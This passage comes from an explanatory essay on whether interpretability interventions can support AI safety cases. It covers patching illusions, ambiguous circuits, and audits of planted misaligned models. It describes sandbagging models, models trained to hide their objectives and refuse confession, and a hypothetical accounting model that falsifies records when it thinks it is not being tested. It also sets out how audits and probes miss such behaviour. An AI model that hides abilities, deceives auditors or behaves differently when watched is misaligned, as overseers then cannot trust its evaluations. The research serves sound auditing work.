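Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task. They used DAS to look for a direction representing which of the two names comes first. Patching along the direction they found in one MLP layer reduced the right name's lead by 46.7%, but patching that layer's whole activation increased the lead by 8%. Earlier work on the circuit had found no significant role for this layer. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, its effect fell to 13.5%. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the layer's output.

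Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and called these cases facts about how networks represent information. They pointed out that natural activations often vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may have a disconnected part too. In a three-unit network from the original paper, removing the disconnected part of the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine eliminated 80% of its effect, so the test for an illusion would have wrongly rejected that direction.

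Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because the 46.7% reduction in the lead changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They interpreted this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper reasonably defended its measure by arguing that a component that consistently removes about half of the lead can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own, because three such components together would change it.

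The reply doesn't resolve the problem with the MLP result, though, because the gap between 46.7% and −8% doesn't depend on the disputed test. The whole activation contains everything the model computed at that point, and copying all of it didn't help. Two genuine pathways inside the layer could in principle cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues thought this implausible, since almost any MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

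The dispute matters less once a developer states the claim precisely. The experiment shows that changing the direction can influence the answer, but it is poor evidence that GPT-2 uses the direction to choose a name.

### How training inflates an effect

Three years later, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, worked out when a trained direction will have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, w the sensitivity of the output to each number, and d a direction of length 1. For small changes:

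effect of the whole activation = w · Δ

effect along d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

largest effect along any direction = ½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|)

In the two-number example, Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the whole activation has an effect of 0 and the best direction has an effect of 1. The effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as (1, −1) does here. Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such a part.

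Tests of this covered 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as changing the prompt. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed it. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3 times as large, depending on the model. Changing only the training objective, so that DAS aimed to match the effect of changing the prompt, gave a median error of 3%. This is strong evidence that most of the excess came from the objective.

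The problem was also common inside the network. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than intervening on the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though intervening on the whole activation had no clear positive effect, alone or combined with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the prompt.

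Some effects were much larger. In one example, researchers patched the activation at a verb while Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review. Patching the whole activation moved the judgement 9% as far as changing the review did, while patching only the trained direction moved it 86% as far. The direction worked mainly by making later attention heads attend more to the verb. When the researchers held attention at its original values, the direction's effect fell to 9%.

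Reviewers should therefore ask for the effect of the whole activation alongside the effect of any trained direction. The comparison Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest needs at most five runs per pair of prompts. If the trained direction has the larger effect, the excess isn't extra evidence that the model uses that location. If the whole activation has no effect, reviewers shouldn't treat the trained direction's success as any evidence that the model uses it.

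A direction can pass this check without being genuine. In the three-unit network from the illusion debate, the dormant route has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, directions based on average differences usually have effects close to those of the whole activation. But the A-and-B network shows that these directions can still work through a normally silent unit.

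These experiments also swapped activations between prompts in models without assistant training. They didn't cover steering or ablation, so their numbers are not a sound basis for discounting an experiment that suppresses test recognition. The researchers warn that an edit trained to remove a behaviour might leave intact the mechanism the model itself uses to produce it, but they haven't tested this.

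### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if every activation is natural, more than one explanation may fit the test results. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data can't determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", then combine the results.

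The researchers first ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these 85 subnetworks as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried out their steps. Neurons matched a step only if swapping their activations had the same effect as changing that step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so interventions couldn't establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

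Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for known algorithms rose from eight to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

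These are still toy networks, and stricter tests might rule out many of the explanations. Some explanations also differ only in where they place the same algorithm, which may not matter to a safety case. But the result is a serious problem for anyone using a circuit to claim that a model lacks some mechanism. Even if a developer can explain a model's answers without any step that checks whether the model is being tested, another explanation that includes such a step might fit the same experiments equally well.

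### How stable circuits are in language models

Researchers can check whether different reasonable choices of method lead to the same circuit, even though they can't list every explanation of a language model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small on the name-copying task. It varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the score, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file with a regulator, for example that the behaviour depends on a few connections in late layers.

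Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is located in early layers (41.1%), followed by late layers (28.5%). Standardising the score, which was the most influential choice, only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%.

Much of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but choosing different settings could still lead a developer to a different conclusion about where a behaviour happens.

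It is less clear whether these circuits represent different mechanisms. Mahale thinks they do, contrary to Bayat Makou and colleagues, because the circuits agreed barely more than chance on which examples they got right. But 2,492 of the 7,561 circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% as circuits grew. Circuits that barely work are weak evidence about whether good ones share a mechanism. The circuits at the upper end of that range gave the same answer on 92% of examples.

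The choice of examples alone can also make results unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that it varied a lot between prompts of the same kind. Circuit searches amplified this variation. The researchers recommend repeating the whole search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) likewise describes how swapping in equivalent examples of a concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

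A stable result can still be a false alarm, so researchers also need a control with no learned mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. These responses appeared because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper recommends running interpretability methods on networks with random weights. If a method finds a similar "deception circuit" in a random network, its result on the trained model is little evidence of deception.

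### Prompts, strength and side effects

An effect that an intervention creates may also be specific to the prompts used to find it. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effects of DAS persisted with new names but often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction. Wu and colleagues criticised an experiment on factual recall for training a direction on one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. That direction could produce the desired answer without revealing anything about how the model stores facts. At a minimum, developers should test trained directions on new kinds of prompts, not just new examples of the same kind.

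Strong enough steering can change almost any behaviour, and it may also damage the abilities that the behaviour depends on. Suppose the accounting company suppresses test recognition more strongly and the number of falsified records rises from four to 30. If ordinary arithmetic mistakes also rise from 20 to 200, some of the "falsified" records may be errors. The company could repeat the experiment with a random steering vector of the same length. If that produced 25 falsified records, most of the rise would probably be unrelated to test recognition.

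Damage can also hide a dangerous disposition. To cover up a mistake, the model has to notice it, find the right records and change them consistently. Suppose it attempts this in 0.5% of tasks and succeeds 80% of the time, so that 1,000 tasks produce four falsified records. Suppressing test recognition raises the rate of attempts to 5%, but the steering also makes the model so clumsy that only 8% of attempts succeed:

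1,000 × 0.005 × 0.80 = 4

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 4

The model has become ten times as likely to attempt a cover-up, but the company's count of successful cover-ups hasn't changed. The company should count failed attempts too. It should also check whether the steered model can still do ordinary accounting, because a null result from a badly damaged model is almost no evidence that the disposition is absent.

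### The usual direction of error

The table summarises how each method tends to fail. It includes probes for comparison.

| Method | Misses causes? | Invents causes? | Misstates their size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | Often, if another component can do the same job | Sometimes, because zero may be an unnatural value | Too small if other components compensate, too large if it removes unrelated information |
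| Ablation to an average or another input's value | Often, for the same reason | Sometimes, because even an average may be unnatural | Usually too small if other components compensate |
| Noising | Often, if there are substitutes or the component does the same thing on both prompts | Sometimes, if the mixed activations switch on a hidden route | Too small with substitutes, and can be large for a component that only works with others |
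| Denoising | Often, if the component needs others that are still altered | Sometimes, and it can credit a late component with earlier work | Too small for components that need partners |
| Patching a trained direction | Sometimes, if the cause involves more directions than the method allows | Often, by using a dormant route | Usually too large if training rewards a bigger effect |
| Steering towards a behaviour | Often, if the direction is only one of several causes | Often, because the model may not normally use the direction | Either way, depending on strength |
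| Suppressing a direction | Often, if the model represents the same thing elsewhere | Sometimes, through general damage | Either way, because damage can imitate or hide an effect |
| Automated circuit search | Often, if it relies on noising | Sometimes, including in random networks | Varies with the prompts and settings |
| Probe | Sometimes, if the information has a form that the probe can't decode | Often, because the model may not use what the probe decodes | Doesn't measure causal effects |

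## Measuring how often a method misses a planted mechanism

If the reviewer of a safety case knows only that suppressing a direction often misses its target, they can't tell whether a null result should halve their suspicion or barely change it. They need a number for the miss rate, and the direct way to get one is to plant known mechanisms in models and count how many the method misses.

In a language model, the test fire is a mechanism that researchers plant on purpose. A good test has four steps:

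1. One team builds a set of models. Some contain the mechanism, and the rest are decoys that went through similar training without it.
2. The same team confirms that the mechanism works, for instance by checking that the model misbehaves when its trigger is present.
3. A separate team, which doesn't know which models are decoys, applies the method and commits to an answer for each model.
4. Both teams compare the answers with the truth and count misses and false alarms separately.

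The accounting company could do this for its own experiment by training 20 copies of its model to falsify records whenever they don't recognise a test, and another 20 on ordinary bookkeeping. Researchers would then suppress test recognition in all 40 and flag any model that falsified more records as a result. If they flagged 14 of the models trained to falsify records and three of the others, the miss rate would be 6/20, or 30%, and the false-alarm rate would be 3/20, or 15%. Anthropic had no figures like these for realism steering when it published its April report.

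The test needs decoys because a method that flags every model would never miss a planted flaw. It also needs blinding because researchers who know where the flaw is can keep adjusting the steering strength until it appears, which they couldn't do with a real model.

### Compiled programs

The most precise tests use networks that are constructed instead of trained. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which component carries out each step and can count the components a method misses. InterpBench, a collection of benchmark models for circuit searches, includes 129 programs compiled this way.

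Most of these programs lack the interaction effects that make real models hard to study. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects in all 129 programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

This happens because Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions of the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs. The effects of two changes therefore usually just add up. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines a component's output with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts.

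In those 99 programs, noising and denoising give the same result, whereas in GPT-2 they can differ greatly. A circuit search that fails on a compiled program is probably broken. But a search could score perfectly on most of the collection without being tested on a backup mechanism, so its score would be almost no evidence of how often it misses redundant causes.

### What simply asking would have revealed

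Trained models are more realistic. Model organisms are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 of them from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each one learned a random rule for answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, using one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the other 90.

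The researchers also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and others to give a confident but false explanation, and they gave the rest no training in explaining it. This guards against the common mistake of crediting an interpretability tool with finding a flaw that the auditor might have found just as well by asking the model.

The table gives the percentage of decisions that the agent predicted correctly.

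| Extra information for the agent | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced the answer. It added between four and five points to the agent's score on models without explanation training. The agent's score for naming the right facts rose more, from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but the agent still struggled to work out the rule's exact thresholds.

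Zhong and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference between tools. Relevance patching scores depended mainly on whether a fact was part of the rule. Scores from most of the other tools depended much more on which fact it was, so they were more informative about the question than about the decision. This is mildly encouraging for interventions, since a gradient estimates the effect of a change, but the main comparison didn't include ablation or steering.

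### When steering makes an audit worse

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did test steering, on behaviours closer to those in a safety case. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to one country, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained half of the models on sample conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

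With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was purely behavioural, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent missed what had been planted because it wasted time on these false leads.

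Other internal tools did better on some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with the stronger training, they averaged between three and four points below chat.

Internal tools weren't always needed, even where they helped. Among the easier models, chat alone exposed a hidden opposition to AI regulation in one run out of 16. Sparse autoencoders raised that to eight, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But two behavioural tools raised it to 15. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. The agent found it by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote users who said they worked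 at Anthropic, which reflected its training data.

The 22.3% figure comes from one agent with one budget and one way of using the tool, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the miss rate of steering. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered plain-text continuation without the helper model, the agent never used it in two thirds of runs. A developer therefore has to test the whole procedure with the people or agents who will carry it out. AuditBench also provides no false-alarm rate, because every model had something to find and the agent knew it.

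### Blind games with and without decoys

In a similar 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit its reward system, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) add in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques in the exercise. The score of three out of four therefore doesn't measure internal methods alone. Because the exercise used a single planted flaw, the score is better evidence of how teams differ than of how flaws differ.

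*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three decoys with harmless oddities designed to look suspicious. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by analysing transcripts, trying different prompts and training probes on the models' activations.

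The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three decoys, for a miss rate of 1/2 and a false-alarm rate of 3/3. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the decoys' oddities, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust the probes. Without the decoys, catching one of two sandbaggers would have looked like a partial success.

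In a later phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the decoys too, and the team classified only two of the five models correctly. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes remove a flaw more reliably than detect it.

After the game, the researchers found that some other internal methods looked promising. They rightly treated this as weak evidence, because by then they knew the answers. They also declined to estimate detection rates from the ten models in their practice and final games. Such estimates would not have been useful, because the exact 95% interval for one miss out of two extends from about 1% to 99%.

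### Anthropic's four exercises

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had run four exercises to test its auditing process on deliberately misaligned models, and that the audit had missed the model in the latest. That model misbehaved only under working conditions that neither the audit nor the company's current internal use reproduced. But Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its training monitor detected the data that had taught the model to behave this way.

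These audits were largely behavioural, so the miss isn't evidence of how well steering or patching detects planted mechanisms. Interventions might not have helped, since patching can't reveal a mechanism that no prompt in the audit activates.

The result should still make a reviewer more cautious, but by how much depends on what four trials can establish. If the true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the probability of at most one miss in four is

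(1 − m)⁴ + 4m(1 − m)³

If each audit misses the planted mechanism with probability m, the probability of at most one miss in four audits falls to 2.5% when m is about 81%. The probability of at least one miss, 1 − (1 − m)⁴, falls to 2.5% when m is about 0.6%. The exact 95% interval for m therefore runs from 0.6% to 81%, so one miss in four audits is consistent with both an auditing process that almost never fails and one that fails four times out of five.

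A clean record wouldn't have helped much. With no misses in n trials, a reviewer who cares only about the upper limit can solve

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

After four trials with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 53%. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 59 trials with no misses, or 93 with one miss. The table uses the stricter two-sided interval, with 2.5% in each tail.

| Trials | Misses | Observed miss rate | Exact 95% interval |
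|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.6% to 81% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 72 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| 100 | 25 | 25% | 17% to 35% |

The accounting company's imaginary 20 planted models would thus leave it unsure whether it misses one flaw in eight or more than half.

### What counts as a trial

It isn't even clear that Anthropic's record is one miss in four. A footnote describes four earlier studies *besides* the missed one, and some of them covered several models:

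- Human investigators found the flaw in one model based on Haiku 3.5. This was the only exercise in which Anthropic had worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find.
- An automated audit found seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had given to Sonnet 3.5 through its system prompt.
- The same kind of audit rated all four misaligned versions of Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than their ordinary counterparts. A short manual review found very worrying behaviour in all four, but also some worrying behaviour in the counterparts.
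- A person working with an automated agent identified three hostile versions of Sonnet 4.5, and didn't flag two harmless ones.

Counting each model or behaviour as a trial and adding the latest miss gives four misses in 19, with an interval from 6% to 46%. This count is less informative than it looks because the 19 trials don't measure the same thing. An instruction in a system prompt is very different from a goal that a model learned in training, and the investigators used different methods. A reviewer should ask for the count from trials that match the claim, even if there are fewer of them.

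Repeated runs on the same flaw cause a similar problem. AuditBench has 896 runs per tool, but only 14 behaviours with 64 runs each. Chat alone exposed one behaviour, withholding information from people who might harm animals, in 60 of its 64 runs, and another, deferring to users who are wrong, in only 17. If the correlation between runs on the same behaviour is ρ, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative is roughly

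896 / (1 + 63ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, that is about 28. More runs would give a better estimate of how often the agent finds these 14 behaviours, but the next model might have a behaviour that isn't among them.

### Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones

Even a thousand varied trials would measure only how often a method misses planted flaws. A reviewer needs to know how often it misses flaws that arise by accident, and the two rates may be very different.

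Szablewski and colleagues showed how much the detectability of a quirk depends on how it was planted. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in the strength of the behaviour therefore couldn't explain most of the differences in how easy it was to detect.

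Those differences were large. In one experiment, the researchers trained new models on the outputs of the original ones. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones. Steering also tended to do worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, which is worrying because a natural flaw would also come from normal training. The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which developers often don't have for a real model.

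The models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the percentages won't apply to a frontier model. But a developer who reports a miss rate from only one way of planting flaws may have unknowingly chosen one that makes them unusually easy to find.

The error can also go the other way, because planting a flaw can damage a model, and a damaged model may be harder to read than a natural one. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method and found that the originals had lost some conversational ability. The models that regained the most were also the ones whose rules became easier to recover with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words. They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. This is a correlation for one tool, so it is a reason to check planted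 models for damage, not to assume that real flaws are easier to find.

Behaviours that nobody planted provide a more direct test of transfer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

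They then asked whether three tools that read activations would help an AI agent predict the effects of such edits. All three had succeeded on planted quirks, but none helped more than reading the transcript did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it activates concepts unrelated to the prompt. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt, and the tools rarely showed which part mattered.

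The study excluded steering and patching because an agent that could intervene could nearly run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Its null result doesn't directly apply to interventions, but the same approach could test them. A developer could collect cases where deleting a clue from the prompt, such as a sign that the task is a test, changes what the model does. The developer could then restore the clue, suppress the matching direction in the model's activations, and check whether the behaviour changes in the same way. Each case where it doesn't would be a miss on a natural cause.

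Redundancy is the hardest part of the problem to settle. Brief extra training might create one route to a behaviour, while a disposition that a model picks up gradually in many contexts might have several. If so, ablation would miss natural flaws more often than planted ones. Developers can measure redundancy in the planted mechanism by patching it in both directions and reporting the interaction. If the interaction is close to zero, as in the compiled programs, the test contains little of the redundancy that causes ablation to fail.

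### Tight bounds on a biased number

Some researchers have tried to make interventions more trustworthy by improving the statistics. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) requires researchers to define exactly what they are measuring, as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated ranges of inputs and interventions. The method then puts an interval around that average.

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if researchers choose the number of tests in advance. In practice they often look at the results as they come in and stop when the results look good. Asiaee's simplest interval allows for this by spreading the permitted error, δ, over every possible stopping point. After n tests, its half-width is

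√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same type of interval with a fixed number of tests. A more elaborate version gives a narrower interval when scores vary little, and narrowed it to about 0.005 in GPT-2. Researchers can also test suspicious components more often without distorting the average if they give each result less weight. For example, if they test a component four times as often as planned, each of its results counts a quarter as much.

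Asiaee applied this to the name-copying task in GPT-2 small. Restoring a 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% of the model's normal score on average, and the more elaborate method certified the circuit after only 102 tests. After 110 tests, it also certified a circuit containing just the three name movers, which omits all the backup heads. Both certificates can be correct because a circuit can restore the behaviour without being complete.

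The measured agreement also depends on the choice of interventions. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a simplified version agreed with the original 98% of the time when researchers swapped each internal value with a probability of 10%, but only 56% of the time when the probability was 50%. A certificate based on the milder test would therefore not show that the simplified version is reliable under the harsher one.

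None of this corrects a bias in the measurement. Head B contributed 1.0 but showed an effect of only 0.1, and more tests would only narrow the interval around 0.1. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a quantity from determining whether it captures the causal structure that researchers care about.

The method may be more useful for safety cases if developers apply it to the planted tests. They could score each miss as 1 and each detection as 0, so that the average is the miss rate. This would guard against developers adding trials until the record looks good, which the figure of 59 trials does not. The simplest interval is far too conservative, since it would need about 4,200 trials without a miss to bring the upper limit on the miss rate below 5%. Most developers would do better to use the more elaborate version or commit publicly to a number of trials in advance. In either case, the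 limit would apply only to the kinds of flaw they planted.

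## Calculating how far to discount the evidence

The probability that a mechanism is present after a search finds nothing depends on the method's miss rate, its false alarm rate, and how plausible the mechanism was before the search. So if a method misses 40% of planted mechanisms, a null result on a new model doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that the mechanism is there. Geneticists, epidemiologists and medical statisticians have long worked with methods that err in a known direction, and reviewers can borrow many of their techniques.

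### Deleting genes one at a time and in pairs

Only about 20% of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are essential for survival in standard laboratory conditions. Deleting one gene at a time can therefore make the other 80% seem unimportant. *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes how geneticists check this by disabling genes in pairs. Robots cross a strain that has one mutated gene with an array of strains that each have a different one, then select the offspring that inherited both mutations. Researchers measure how large the resulting colonies grow.

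The measurement needs a baseline. If W is a strain's growth as a fraction of normal, the usual assumption is that the effects of two unrelated mutations multiply:

expected growth = W(A) × W(B)

If deleting one gene leaves 90% of normal growth and deleting another leaves 80%, deleting both should leave 72%. If the double mutant grows at only 40%, each gene may have been compensating for the loss of the other. Among about 23 million double mutants, the project found about 550,000 (2.4%) that grew less than expected, though not all of these pairs are genes that can substitute for each other.

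Substitutes are much more common among duplicated genes, which descend from a single ancestral gene. *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* (Dean, Davis and colleagues, 2008) reports how well yeast grew after losing one or both genes in each of 201 such pairs. In 69 pairs (34%), deleting both genes did significantly more damage than expected from the two single deletions. In 49 of those, yeast survived the loss of either gene but not both. Among 90 control pairs of unrelated genes, only two showed more damage than expected, about as many as would occur by chance.

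They also calculated how much of a pair's joint contribution the single deletions hide:

R = (W(A) × W(B) − W(A and B)) / (1 − W(A and B))

If each single deletion leaves 95% of normal growth and the double deletion leaves 50%, R is about 0.8, so single deletions would miss about four fifths of what the two genes contribute to growth. Dean and colleagues could measure R reliably for only 30 pairs, and it was above 0.29 for half of them.

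The share of redundant pairs varied a lot with what the genes do. Of the 36 pairs that encode parts of the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins, 30 were redundant, compared with 39 of the 165 other pairs. An average over all genes would have been a poor guide to either group. This supports Mueller's suspicion that the causes an ablation misses aren't a random sample, and suggests that a developer shouldn't apply a redundancy rate measured on grammar circuits to deception.

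Rates of redundancy don't transfer well between organisms either. Redundancy is common enough to matter, but it varies too much to assume in any given case. *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs* (Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2020) tested about 400 pairs of related genes in three lines of human cancer cells. In 24 pairs, or 6%, losing both genes was lethal or severely harmful, although single-gene screens had missed them. The yeast study selected pairs differently and used different thresholds, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But *BaCoN (Balanced Correlation Network) improves prediction of gene buffering* also notes that the vast majority of related genes don't cover for each other.

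*Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening* reports that single-gene screens failed to identify the MEK and ERK proteins as critical for cancer cells. Each belongs to a family of closely related proteins, and drugs often block several members of a family at once.

A deletion can seem harmless because of redundancy or because the test conditions don't require the deleted component. Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren (2017), in *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation*, examined 784 yeast strains in which deleting a gene had almost no effect on the activity of other genes. They attributed 29% of these null results to redundancy and 71% to testing under conditions in which yeast didn't need the gene. The 71% includes every case that didn't meet their strict criteria for redundancy, so some of those genes probably had undetected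 backups. Pairwise deletion doesn't reveal genes that matter only under untested conditions. Dede and colleagues found no effect for two well-known pairs of substitutes, most likely because their cell lines didn't need the protein complex to which those genes contribute. The equivalent for a language model is a mechanism that none of the test prompts activates.

### Correcting for bias in epidemiology

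Epidemiologists often can't run experiments, so they have to rely on records and interviews. Participants may misremember what they were exposed to, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Recruiting more of them doesn't help. Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, explain how to replace a general warning about such errors with a calculation:

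1. List the ways in which the result could be wrong.
2. Write an equation that connects the observed result to the true one.
3. Give each unknown in the equation a value or a range, using validation studies where they exist.
4. Recalculate the result, then repeat with other plausible values.

The standard equation for misclassified cases carries over directly to a search for important components:

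true number = (number flagged − false-alarm rate × number tested) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a search with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 14 of 100 attention heads. The best estimate is that about 11 heads matter if the search's sensitivity is 90%, and about 16 if it is 60%. If the search had flagged only three heads, the equation would give a negative number. Lash and colleagues advise investigating impossible answers like this, because the assumed error rates may conflict with the data.

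Research on power lines shows why this matters. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked magnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia. Conventional pooling put the relative risk between about 1.3 and 2.3, where 1 means no effect, and some groups called for expensive measures such as moving power lines. A bias analysis produced a much wider range, which easily included both no effect and effects too large to fit other data. Pooling the studies had made the estimate look precise without removing the errors they might share.

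Lash and colleagues call bias analysis essential when a report recommends an action and the decision is sensitive to bias. Both conditions hold for any safety case that relies on a null result. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, also urges researchers to replace qualitative remarks about bias with estimates. Anthropic admitted that it had no direct evidence of realism steering's reliability, but it gave no estimate of the possible bias, so readers had to guess how much to lower their confidence.

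An outside reviewer could do this calculation from a developer's risk report, without the raw data, if the report contained enough numbers. Lash (2007), in *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, corrected published results on two pesticides and cancer without the individual records. He chose a probability distribution for each source of error, drew a value at random from each and adjusted the results. He repeated the draws and adjustments many times to get a range of adjusted results.

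A reviewer who knows which way a method errs may correct only for errors in that direction. Lash and colleagues say that a null result should make researchers look hard at errors that pull estimates towards zero, but they warn that researchers who select errors by direction will reach biased conclusions. They say the final analysis should include every error that might be large. A reviewer who corrected an ablation result for missed causes but ignored general damage to the model would be selecting errors by direction.

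In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to make the list of errors more complete. Researchers first describe the ideal trial, with perfect measurements and nobody dropping out, then list each way the real study departs from it. For the accounting company, the ideal experiment would use a model that can't tell tests from real work but is otherwise unchanged. The actual experiment falls short if the steering vector represents only the format of a test, if suppression makes the model less competent, or if the simulated tasks never include a situation that might lead the model to falsify records. Wijesuriya and colleagues also used simulations to show why researchers should correct for all the errors together. Correcting for them one at a time produces several answers, none of which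 accounts for every error.

### Giving flawed studies less weight

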